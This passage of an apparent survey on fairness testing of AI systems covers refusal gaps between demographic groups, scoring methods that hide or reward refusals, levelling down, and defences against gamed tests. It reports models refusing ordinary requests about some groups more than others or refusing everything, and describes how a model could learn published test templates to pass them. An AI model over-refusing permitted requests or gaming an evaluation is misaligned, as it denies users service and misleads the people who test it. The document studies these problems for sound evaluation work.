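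*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 2 refused prompts with Muslim-associated names far more often than those with White-associated names. The older Llama 1 never refused, but 6% of its answers were harmful. The largest Llama 2 model gave almost no harmful answers but refused 44% of the prompts. In 9% of all its responses, the explanation for the refusal was harmful. For example, when the sentence was about Mohammed signing up his children for an activity, the model declined to suggest anything that might promote violence, but for John it suggested an art class. A toxicity classifier scored every response as non-toxic, presumably because the refusals were polite.

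Li and colleagues changed the user's identity instead of the subject of the request. Each conversation began with a short introduction, followed by a request for restricted information or a political argument. GPT-3.5 refused conservative requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones. It also refused women's requests for restricted information more often than men's.

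The political gaps are large, but the gender gap is less certain. GPT-3.5 wrote five introductions for each group, and only the women's mentioned their gender. When the researchers compared two sets of introductions for the same race, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so the gender gap could partly reflect the particular introductions used. The study also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some of 22 test users but not all. This makes differences easier to find, but the rates don't show how often ordinary users would be refused.

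These models are all old now, but their results still show that refusal rates can differ depending on who a request describes or who makes it, so a tester should vary the two separately.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Refusing a harmful request protects the group that the request targets. A system that writes insults about one nationality but refuses to write them about another protects the first nationality less.

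Khorramrouz and Levy tested whether models refuse requests about some groups more often than others, using 800 templates adapted from an existing dataset of harmful prompts. Inserting each of 41 groups into every template produced 32,800 prompts, which they gave to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Across the models, refusals were most common for requests about transgender people, Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, and least common for requests about men, women, Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists. The models also complied more often with requests about heterosexual people than with requests about people of any other sexual orientation.

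The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. The paper gives two p-values for that exception, 0.087 and 0.209, and only the second matches its test statistic. The study's counts also imply that GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five gender groups, so at most 156 could show a difference. By the same calculation, Llama refused 301 templates for all five groups.

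The researchers ran each prompt only once, but random variation should largely average out over 800 templates. Their chi-square test treated the groups' responses as independent, although every group received the same templates. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to explain the significant results. Errors in distinguishing partial refusals from compliance are a bigger concern, because the test used all three categories.

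Another test covered 24 combined groups, such as Mexican men, using half the templates. When both groups had high refusal rates, the combined group's rate usually fell between the two. When one group had a high rate and the other a low one, the combined group's rate was generally close to the higher one.

Refusals also differed in length. Khorramrouz and Levy compared lengths using only templates that a model refused for every group within an attribute. On average, refusals were longer for requests targeting men than for those targeting other gender groups. Length varied much more between models. Llama's refusals averaged 13 to 16 tokens (words or parts of words) for gender, nationality and religion, while Gemini's averaged 105 to 123. GPT-4o's averaged 20 for nationality, 28 for religion and 111 for gender. A longer refusal might explain the problem or offer an alternative, but it might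 also be a lecture, so length alone doesn't show which group receives better treatment.

### When a bias test discards refusals

Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring the text. Kashif and colleagues examined what this removes, using small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model answered two sets of 60 prompts, with two versions of each prompt, once per version, giving 360 responses per set. Prompts in the first set asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a particular mental health condition. Prompts in the second asked what action to take, for instance on a request for housing assistance.

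Only Llama refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.31). In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07). The difference in refusal rates rose from 38 to 42 percentage points, but the ratio fell because Llama also refused more prompts about Americans.

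The researchers then scored the responses with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex detect words from a list, and toxic-bert is a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four are language models used as judges: two sizes of Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The table shows how much bias four of the seven instruments measured in responses about North Koreans, relative to responses about Americans. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

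| Instrument | Feelings, refusals removed | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals removed | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | Undefined | Undefined |

Including the refusals lowered every ratio except HurtLex's. So on most of the instruments that could distinguish between responses, the group that Llama refused more often appeared to face less bias. The other three instruments were little help because toxic-bert flagged none of the refusals and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind. Mistral flagged nothing in the second set, so its ratio is undefined there.

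HurtLex's increase was an accident. Its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words, so every refusal counted as hurtful. After the researchers removed that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

A punctuation mismatch nearly hid the refusal gap. Llama wrote 20 refusals in the second set with a curly apostrophe, which the original search for "I can't" didn't match. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans, and missing them lowered the count from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. The search also wrongly flagged four responses in the first set, again all for North Koreans, because a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared inside a real answer. A tester should standardise punctuation and check by hand both the responses a detector flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

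The cause of the gap is uncertain. North Korea is under international sanctions, and Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may have reacted to the sanctions rather than to nationality itself. Testing other nationalities, from both sanctioned and unsanctioned countries, would help separate the two explanations. The refusals also came from one compressed model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers designed the prompts to provoke bias. The study shows that standard scoring can miss a refusal gap, but it can't show how common such gaps are or whether today's leading models have them.

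### Why the score of a single response isn't enough

A refusal gap is a difference between two groups' refusal rates, so a single response can't show it. "I can't assist with that request" reads the same whether the model refuses 5% or 95% of requests about a group. The Llama judge identified 10 of the 154 refusals as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals of prompts about Americans because it had no other group's responses to compare.

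A little algebra shows why averaging these scores doesn't solve the problem. For group $g$, let $r_g$ be the refusal rate and $b_g$ the share of completed answers that an instrument flags as biased. Let $c$ be the share of refusals it flags. The overall share flagged is

$$F_g=(1-r_g)\,b_g+r_g\,c .$$

If the instrument never flags a refusal, $c$ is 0 and the ratio between groups $N$ and $A$ becomes

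$$\frac{F_N}{F_A}=\frac{b_N}{b_A}\times\frac{1-r_N}{1-r_A} .$$

The last fraction is below 1 whenever the system refuses prompts about group $N$ more often. In the first set of responses, the three models completed a total of 137 of 180 answers about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans, so the fraction is 137/160, or 0.86. Multiplying the Llama judge's 2.38 by this fraction gives about 2.04, close to the 2.03 in the table.

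Now suppose the completed answers are equally biased for both groups, so that $b_N=b_A=b$. Then

$$F_N-F_A=(r_N-r_A)(c-b) .$$

The group with more refusals looks better treated if the instrument flags refusals less often than answers, and worse treated if it flags refusals more often. The average can't show whether the difference came from refusals or from the content of answers. A refusal detector flags every refusal and no answers, so $c=1$, $b=0$, and the difference is exactly $r_N-r_A$. It also processes one response at a time, but the tester can calculate the gap by comparing its flag rates across groups.

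### Reporting refusals and content separately

Kashif and colleagues recommend a report with two parts: the refusal rate for each group, and the bias in content among completed answers. The first part should give the rates as well as the gap, since a system that refuses everyone equally has no gap. They also recommend a separate category for disclaimers followed by answers. For their first set, with all three models combined, part of the report would look like this:

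| Outcome | American | North Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of all responses | 20 of 180 (11%) | 43 of 180 (24%) |
| Disclaimers, out of completed answers | 28 of 160 (18%) | 8 of 137 (6%) |

Disclaimers were more common for Americans, so combining them with refusals would have hidden part of the refusal gap. Differences in content would appear below these rows. For example, the Llama judge flagged completed answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often.

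In the second part of the report, the completed answers may come from different prompts for each group. If a model refuses the most sensitive prompts about North Koreans but answers the same prompts about Americans, the answers about North Koreans will come from less sensitive prompts on average. The tester can also compare content using only the prompts that the model answered for both groups, which is fairer but may leave little data. Llama completed only 17 answers about North Koreans in the first set, so there could be at most 17 such pairs.

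### Identity terms in image filters

Text filters provide the clearest evidence that identity-related content can trigger mistaken blocks. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services on online comments, plot summaries and other texts. The services generally flagged acceptable texts about seven of nine groups, including men and White people, more often than acceptable texts overall. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The mistakes followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent.

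Most of those texts weren't swapped sets, so the groups' texts could also differ in subject. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, built by systematically varying their components, including the group mentioned (125 in all). The systems gave identical sentences markedly different hate-speech scores, especially for certain groups. A tester therefore can't assume one product's filter will behave like another's.

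*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) comes closest to a swap test of identity terms for image generators. The researchers put gender identity terms into ten templates and requested four images per prompt from each of three generators. DALL·E 2 accepted a prompt about a smiling person stroking a dog when it used "man", "woman" or "person", but refused some versions that included "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender". The researchers suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" together with one of those terms. Because "cisgender" also caused refusals, the filter may have reacted to the mention of gender identity more than to the particular group.

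Ungless and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's filter returned black squares most often for the term "transgender". The filter sometimes blocked only one of the four images from a prompt, so it must have been reacting to the image. But they don't report block rates for each term, and four images per prompt would be too few to estimate those rates well.

Two other studies from 2023 measured filters without swapping terms. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* calculated that a filter for sexually explicit images would block 4.8% of pictures of feminine-looking people and 3.1% of pictures of masculine-looking people. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* used 4,614 captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion, whose filter flagged 36 of the resulting images. Captions of pictures of women contributed strongly to the flags, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the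 generator drew women in a more sexual way or the filter was stricter with images of women.

The commercial audit by Riccio and colleagues included 20 prompts about ethnicity and religion, which the five generators rarely or never blocked. Across all 161 prompts, however, 24% of attempts triggered some form of moderation, and two generators blocked "an obese person". The researchers didn't repeat the prompts, so some of these blocks could have happened by chance.

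The newest paired test has the right design but varies dialect instead of identity terms. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless image prompts in five English dialects. One open-source text filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English. As a control, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each prompt until its CLIP vector was as far from the original as the dialect version's was. The typos didn't reproduce the effect, so the filter wasn't just reacting to unusual spelling.

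None of these studies reports how often a current image product blocks each version of a harmless prompt when only a term for race, religion or gender changes and each version is sent repeatedly. A tester could measure this by replacing the dialects in Kim and colleagues' design with identity terms and adding placebo modifiers. With an open generator, the tester can also save each picture before the filter checks it, then have people judge whether the block was justified. Their judgments would help show whether the generator had sexualised the picture or the filter was too strict.

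A test for uneven refusals needs many requests because harmless prompts may rarely be blocked. A tester would need about 2,300 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between block rates of 1% and 2%. Generating that many pictures is expensive, but a tester who can run the text filter separately can test it with the prompts alone.

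## Passing the test with refusals, bland answers or repeated templates

A system that refuses everybody passes a test for uneven refusals. Every other measure of a gap between groups has the same weakness, because a system can get a perfect result by serving all groups equally badly.

### Why ignoring the prompt closes the gap

Let $P_a$ and $P_b$ be the distributions of outputs for two groups. If a system ignores the prompt, both groups' outputs come from the same distribution $Q$, and any distance $d$ between them is

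$$d(P_a,P_b)=d(Q,Q)=0 .$$

The result is the same whatever $Q$ contains, whether a refusal, a grey square or one excellent photograph. If the outputs vary at random, the measured gap will be at the noise floor instead of exactly zero, and the test will still detect no difference.

A system can also ignore the prompt some of the time. Suppose it returns a stock output with probability $\lambda$, whichever group the user names, and otherwise behaves as before. The difference in means and the Wasserstein distance both shrink by the same factor:

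$$\Delta'=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta,\qquad W_1'=(1-\lambda)\,W_1 .$$

Replacing 30% of all pictures with a stock picture shrinks a gap of 10 percentage points to 7, although no group's pictures have improved.

This argument applies to outcomes that a tester can score from the output alone. To score whether a picture shows the requested group, the tester also needs the prompt. A stock picture of a man would be right for every "man surgeon" prompt and wrong for every "woman surgeon" prompt, a gap of 100 points. A stock picture of a surgeon in a cap and mask, seen from behind, would avoid this gap because it hides the surgeon's gender.

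Suppose three image generators each receive 200 requests for a picture of a male surgeon and 200 for a picture of a female surgeon. Different people judge whether each picture is useful, so even identical pictures can get different verdicts. An automatic scorer also rates the pictures for quality.

| Outcome | Model A: useful but uneven | Model B: refuses everyone | Model C: one stock picture |
|---|---|---|---|
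| Useful results, men | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Useful results, women | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Gap in useful results | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average quality score, men and women | 0.72, 0.66 | No pictures | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Similarity within each group | 0.60 | No pictures | 1.00 |

Models B and C tie for the smallest gap, and Model A has the largest. Yet someone who asks for a picture of a woman surgeon gets a useful one 80% of the time from Model A, 30% of the time from Model C and never from Model B. Model A also does better than the other two on requests for men. The quality scorer doesn't correct the ranking, because it gives the well-made stock picture the highest score.

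### Levelling down

A developer who replaced Model A with Model B or C to close the gap would be levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods for classifiers do the same, reaching equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. A bank, for example, can equalise approval rates across groups by approving every loan application or none.

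Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with lung-cancer screening. Suppose a system finds 90% of the cancers in one group and 80% in another. Missing a further 10% of the cancers in the first group would make the rates equal but help nobody. They relate the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They also criticise reporting only the gap. If the gap falls from 10 points to zero, both rates may now be 90%, or both may be 50%.

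Their remedy is a minimum rate constraint. If $r_g$ is the rate of good outcomes for group $g$, the usual rule limits the difference between groups, and the alternative sets a floor $\tau$ for each one:

$$|r_a-r_b|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \min_g r_g\ge\tau .$$

With a floor of 75%, only Model A passes. With a floor of 85%, all three models fail, and Model A's developer can pass only by improving the model's pictures of women, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling up.

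Someone who values equality for its own sake could reply that unequal service is insulting even when everyone is served fairly well, so a small loss for the better-served group may be worth accepting. That is a reason to keep measuring the gap, but it doesn't justify Model B, which no longer does what the system was built to do.

When an outcome is harmful, lowering every group's rate is an improvement rather than levelling down. If 8% of harmless prompts about women and 2% of those about men produce sexualised pictures, blocking all such pictures closes the gap and leaves both groups better off. A tester therefore has to decide whether an outcome is a benefit or a harm before setting a floor or a ceiling on its rate.

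### A bias score of zero from models that didn't answer

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a real case from the company's use of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. In one example, from the documentation for a version of the test (UK Government BEIS's *BBQ*), a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "Can't be determined", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype about age.

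Anthropic used a bias score that runs from −1, for strong bias against the stereotype, to 1, for strong bias in line with it. Some of its models scored 0, which the company at first took as progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had run a control to check that the models were answering the questions at all. The models weren't answering them, and Anthropic concluded that the results were technically unbiased but also useless.

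The post doesn't describe what the models produced instead of answers, so the cause could have been excessive caution or something more mundane, such as the format of the prompts. Either would have produced the same score. Anthropic notes in the same post that Claude sometimes responded oddly when a test didn't use the text format it was trained on.

To check whether a model is avoiding stereotypes or just avoiding answering, a tester can add a second version of each question that has a definite answer. If the passage adds that the grandson couldn't get the app to work, the correct answer becomes the grandson. A model that always chooses "Can't be determined" gets the original question right and the new one wrong, while a model that picks the grandfather both times gets both wrong.

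### A fairness score that rewards refusals

Anthropic's score gave credit for missing answers by accident, but Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed the score in *FairCoder* to give credit for refusals. They asked 11 language models to write code for sensitive decisions, such as a function that rates job candidates, and listed attributes like race, gender and age among the possible inputs.

Their refusal rate $R$ is the share of responses that don't use the sensitive attribute. For the remaining responses, $E$ applies the entropy formula from diversity scores to the points each group receives, so equal points give 1. The combined score is

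$$\text{FairScore}=R+E-RE=1-(1-R)(1-E) .$$

If $R$ is 1, the score is 1 whatever $E$ is, so a model that always refuses gets the maximum. Du and colleagues chose this because they consider a model fair if it either declines to use the sensitive attribute or treats the groups evenly. They also wanted a measure that works for models that refuse often, since earlier measures can fail when there are few answers to compare.

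The choice is more reasonable than it first appears, because $R$ includes more than ordinary refusals. It also includes working functions that rate candidates on skills and leave out race, which are usually the best answer for hiring. But because $R$ includes both, FairScore gives the maximum score to "I can't help with that" as well, even though an employer would find that response worthless.

A high $R$ can also hide strong bias in the remaining responses. In the hiring task, CodeLlama-13B left out age 95% of the time and had a FairScore of 0.95. But when it did use age, $E$ was 0.00, which means almost all the points went to one age group.

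Du and colleagues measured usefulness separately by running test cases on 100 of the generated functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest FairScore for writing functions, 0.93, but a pass rate of only 0.68. GPT-4o-mini had a FairScore of 0.82 and a pass rate of 0.95. The researchers see a trade-off between fairness and usefulness, but their figures don't support a general one, since the correlation between FairScore and pass rate across all 11 models is about +0.2. The pass rate may also miss outright refusals, because a response without a function presumably couldn't be sampled.

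The same ambiguity affects their attempt to reduce bias. In the system prompt, they told two models to be fair and not to generate biased code. For test cases about traits such as sympathy and gentleness, Llama2-7B's FairScore rose from 0.66 to 1.00, while Llama3-8B's fell from 0.61 to 0.49. They don't report $R$ and $E$ separately for these scores, so Llama2-7B's perfect score could mean that it began to treat women and men equally, stopped mentioning gender, or stopped writing the test cases.

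### Closing the gap with a single default

A refusal is visible to the user, but a generator that gives every group the same safe picture is harder to catch. *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues, shows how this can happen. They used their framework, SODA, to examine pictures of objects requested for different groups, with prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". The 8,000 images came from five generators and covered cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks.

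GPT-4o recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as the colour of the car, its body type and the background. One of the researchers, who hadn't worked on the extraction, checked 1,040 of these labels and agreed with 92.3% of them. Two other vision-language models produced similar patterns in a smaller test.

SODA has three measures. The first, Base vs. Demographic Divergence, is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pictures for a group and the pictures from the neutral prompt. Cross-Demographic Disparity is the average divergence between pairs of groups, so it is a between-group gap. Visual Attribute Concentration measures how uniform the pictures for one prompt are:

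$$\text{VAC}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(1-\frac{H(P^{(a)})}{H_{\max}}\right),$$

where $A$ is the set of attributes, $H(P^{(a)})$ is the entropy of attribute $a$ and $H_{\max}$ is the largest value that entropy could take. If there are five possible body types and all 20 cars are hatchbacks, the concentration for body type is 1. With ten hatchbacks and ten sedans it is 0.57, and with four cars of each type it is 0.

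Pictures for elderly people and women differed most from the neutral pictures, with average divergences of 0.302 and 0.295, compared with 0.222 for middle-aged people and 0.234 for White people. On one measure, the gender disparity in car body type reached the maximum of 1, because men got mostly sedans and women got compact cars or hatchbacks. Some differences went beyond styling. GPT Image-1 printed "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people, and Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro produced menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women".

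In 852 cases, all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. For example, all of Flux's laptops for women were rose gold. Choi and colleagues describe this as 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and demographic group, but there are only 360 such combinations. The percentage fits a total of 3,200, which is five models times eight objects, ten prompts and eight attributes. That total includes the neutral prompts, and uniformity isn't always a stereotype, since GPT Image-1 drew a sedan every time the prompt named no group. The researchers later tested Nano Banana 2, a newer generator from Google, and all 20 of its laptops for women were also rose gold.

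The researchers then tried to reduce the stereotypes by adding an instruction to the prompt. They used only the most polarised cases: three generators, cars and sofas, and three pairs of groups (middle-aged and elderly people, men and women, White and Latinx people). For comparison, they tried two rewordings of "for" that weren't meant to reduce bias. The table gives the average change from the original prompt.

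| Change to the prompt | Disparity between groups | Concentration within groups |
|---|---|---|
| "targeted at" instead of "for" | −0.4% | +6.6% |
| "designed for" instead of "for" | −10.6% | +2.0% |
| "with a wide range of styles" added | −11.6% | +6.8% |
| "avoiding stereotypical styles" added | −30.9% | +8.4% |

The last instruction clearly reduced the gap. Extreme cases tend to look less extreme when measured again, but that can't explain much of the drop, because "targeted at" also required new pictures and barely changed the gap. The other instruction had little more effect than "designed for".

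The generators responded differently to "avoiding stereotypical styles". For GPT Image-1, disparity fell by 32.8% but concentration rose by 9.9%. In a map of its car pictures, the separate clusters for men and women merged into one tight clump. For Qwen-Image, disparity fell by 24.6% but concentration rose by 19.3%. Flux 2 Pro improved on both measures, with disparity down 34.7% and concentration down 5.5%.

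Choi and colleagues call the first pattern homogenisation, in which a generator replaces several stereotypes with one default. A tester who looked only at disparity would miss it. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The changes in concentration were not statistically significant overall, and the average rise of 8.4% is close to the 6.6% rise with "targeted at", which was not meant to reduce bias.

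A shared default is not always worse for the user. If a generator used to draw only hatchbacks for women and only sedans for men, drawing silver sedans for both removes a stereotype and loses little variety, because each group had little to begin with. The loss is greater when the original pictures varied.

### Variety that comes from ignored instructions

A generator can also look varied on a measure of concentration by failing to follow the prompt. Every SODA prompt specified one product and no people, and Choi and colleagues used another model to count the pictures that broke either instruction.

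| Generator | Average concentration | Pictures that broke an instruction | Significant differences from the neutral prompt, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.633 | Negligible | 62 |
| GPT Image-1 | 0.547 | Negligible | 70 |
| Flux 2 Pro | 0.511 | Negligible | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.401 | 56.4% | 18 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.343 | 22.2% | 52 |

The two generators with the most varied pictures also often failed to follow instructions. They might produce several cars or something like a magazine layout instead of one car. The researchers conclude that this variety reflects technical failure more than fairness. Failure can't be the whole explanation, since Imagen 4 had the lowest concentration, meaning the most variety, but failed to follow instructions much less often than Stable Diffusion XL. Recalculating the concentration using only pictures that followed the instructions would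 help, though it would leave only about 9 of every 20 pictures for Stable Diffusion XL.

The last column illustrates the zero-gap argument. Adding a demographic group to the prompt made a significant difference in only 18 of Stable Diffusion XL's 72 comparisons. A test that measured only gaps would have ranked it the fairest of the five models, even though more than half of its pictures didn't show what the prompt asked for.

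Part of the reason is that when a generator's pictures vary a lot, two batches from the same prompt also differ a lot, which raises the noise floor and makes a real difference harder to detect. For prompts about men, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL had almost the same average divergence from the neutral prompt, 0.189 and 0.190, but the difference was significant for seven of eight objects with Qwen-Image and for none with Stable Diffusion XL. Failure to follow the prompt can therefore hide a gap as well as create false variety.

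### Gaming and side effects

These cases are side effects of training, prompting or the way a score is built, and none is evidence that anyone tried to cheat. Anthropic found and published its own mistake, FairScore's treatment of refusals is an open design choice, and GPT Image-1's single default followed from an instruction meant to help.

To game the test deliberately, a developer would have to use knowledge of it. The developer could train the generator on the published templates, or have the prompt rewriter recognise "a photo of a ___ surgeon" and substitute a carefully checked description. The generator would then produce a repeated template good enough to pass, but only for the prompts that testers use.

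A model can also learn a test without anyone intending it. Anthropic points out that models are more likely to encounter a benchmark's questions during training if the benchmark is widely used. Swap-test templates and discussions of the right answers are also on the web.

A tester can't establish the developer's intent from outputs alone, but can use them to narrow down the explanation. Blanket caution affects ordinary requests as well as test prompts. If good behaviour appears only on prompts that resemble published templates, the model has probably learned the test, and the tester would need training records or the rewriter's instructions to tell whether the developer intended this. An innocent side effect may affect users more than cheating does, because a model that has learned to refuse gets worse for everybody, while a model tuned to a few templates behaves as it did before on other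 prompts.

### How well the defences work

A minimum level for each group is the most direct defence. The tester can express it as the share of all requests that lead to a useful result. If the system refuses a share $r_g$ of requests about group $g$, and a share $q_g$ of the completed outputs are useful, that is

$$u_g=(1-r_g)\,q_g .$$

Model B then scores 0 for every group. Model C fails a floor of 75% if people judge usefulness, but it would pass a floor of 0.7 on the automatic quality score, so a floor is only as good as the measure it uses. A floor also allows large gaps between groups above the minimum, such as 99% for one and 76% for another, so it can't replace measuring the gap.

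Testers can catch bland pictures by using a more demanding prompt. A plain portrait against a grey wall satisfies a request for "a surgeon", but not a request for a surgeon stitching a wound under a lamp while a nurse holds a tray. The tester can check each part of the second request, and a generator that produces only plain portraits will fail it for every group.

Measuring within-group variety catches Model C, whose pictures are identical, but on its own this check is easy to pass without producing useful variety. Changing the colour of the wall at random would lower the similarity without giving users anything they wanted, and Stable Diffusion XL got a low concentration by not following instructions. The tester should choose the relevant attributes in advance and count only pictures that follow the prompt. Comparing the same model before and after a fix is also more informative than setting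 an absolute target, because some prompts leave little room for variety.

Counting refusals can change a result drastically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5, reports that treating refusals as failures cut the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. That test measured ability rather than fairness, but dropping refusals from a swap test can change the result just as much if the model refuses some groups more often than others. Some tests now include refusals from the start. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness looks at how often a chatbot refuses and how well it engages with opposing views.

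A refusal count still doesn't show when a product sends a request to a different model. On another benchmark in the same article, Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on those tasks and 22.8% on the tasks that Claude Fable 5 handled itself, though the diverted tasks may have been harder. If a product sent requests about one group to a weaker model more often, that group would get worse answers without any refusals. The tester should therefore record which model responded wherever the product discloses it.

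New templates protect against a model that has learned the old ones. A tester could write 40 templates, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the two halves should show similar gaps until developers start using the public templates or they enter training data. If a later model has an average gap of 2 points on the public half and 8 on the private half, and the difference is larger than the usual variation between templates, exposure to the public templates is the likely cause. That variation can be considerable. For example, replacing "for" with "designed for" reduced SODA's disparity by about a tenth.

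Testers should change the format as well as the wording. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) found that a language model's free-text answers didn't always match its results on multiple-choice tests of bias. A model could therefore have learned to choose the neutral option without learning to write neutral prose. Private templates also become less useful over time, because a company can store every prompt that a tester sends to its product. They also don't help with Model B, which refuses both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

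The last defence is a control prompt that should change the output. If the tester replaces "surgeon" with "baker", the pictures should differ by far more than the noise floor. Model B and Model C show no difference, so they fail this check. Anthropic's first analysis lacked such a control, which takes few images because the expected difference is large.

Changing the occupation won't catch a system that responds to the rest of the prompt but ignores the demographic word, like the over-corrected language model that Huang and colleagues warned about. Catching it takes prompts in which the demographic word should change the output. With images, the tester can check that "a woman surgeon" produces a woman. Testing text requires questions for which different groups should get different answers.

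## What swap tests and diversity scores each miss

Those defences make a swap test harder to pass, but it still misses prompts that don't name a group, which are the only prompts most diversity scores cover.

### Two generators that each pass one test

Suppose a tester gives two image generators, X and Y, the neutral prompt "a doctor" and the swapped prompts "a woman doctor" and "a man doctor". People then rate the quality of the pictures from 0 to 100.

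| Measure | Generator X | Generator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Women in pictures of "a doctor" | 50% | 5% |
| Diversity score | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Quality of "a woman doctor" | 60 | 80 |
| Quality of "a man doctor" | 80 | 80 |
| Between-group gap in quality | 20 points | 0 |

X has a perfect diversity score but makes much worse pictures of women. Y rarely draws a woman unless the user asks for one, but then draws her as well as it draws a man. A tester can't infer one failure from the other, because the diversity score depends only on who appears for the neutral prompt, and the gap depends only on the quality of the pictures for the named groups. In real generators the two failures may still occur together, because a group that is scarce in the training images may be both rare in the output and badly drawn. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of GPT-4o's image generator reported diversity scores, on which X would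 do perfectly.

The two failures also affect users differently. A user of Y who wants a woman doctor can get one by adding a word to the prompt, but naming the group doesn't help a user of X.

A generator like X can raise its average quality by drawing the badly served group less often. If its pictures of each group are equally good with and without the label, X averages 70 for "a doctor", but it would average 79 if it drew women only 5% of the time.

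### Whom recent generators draw by default

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* measured the defaults of two commercial generators in early 2026, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Four prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". Each generator made 400 images per prompt with default settings, for a total of 3,200, and a face-analysis program estimated the gender, race and age of the people shown. The shares of women were:

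| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The generators skew in opposite directions on gender, but both skew towards White people. The program labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as White. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT's. Calculated over the five racial categories in the results, the diversity scores for race are only about 0.12 for Gemini and 0.10 for GPT.

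Scoring all of GPT's images together hides much of its gender imbalance. Its gender diversity score is 0.87 for the combined images but averages 0.57 when each prompt is scored separately.

The results of swap tests that compare against a neutral prompt also depend on how that prompt is worded. A tester who used "a human being" would conclude that GPT Image 1.5 treats men as the default, while one who used "someone" would conclude that it treats women as the default.

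The study also measured skin colour after correcting for lighting. On the ten-point Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin, GPT's averages were around 3.5 and Gemini's ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1. Gemini's faces had darker skin on average even though the two generators had almost the same share of faces labelled White. Part of this difference may come from make-up, because the generators often gave women blush, which could be measured as darker skin.

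The racial shares depend on a single program's classification of generated faces, and both companies have released newer generators since. The study didn't name any groups or score image quality. It can identify a failure like Y's, but it can't show whether either generator also has X's problem.

### How training for balance works

A developer can raise a low diversity score by training the generator to draw groups more evenly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, do this with reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it earns a high reward. Their method, Fair-GRPO, generates 20 images for each prompt and uses classifiers to label the gender, age group and race of the person in each image. The rarer a label is within the batch, the higher the reward. For an attribute with two categories, the reward for an image with label $k$ is essentially

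$$r(k)=\log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k},$$

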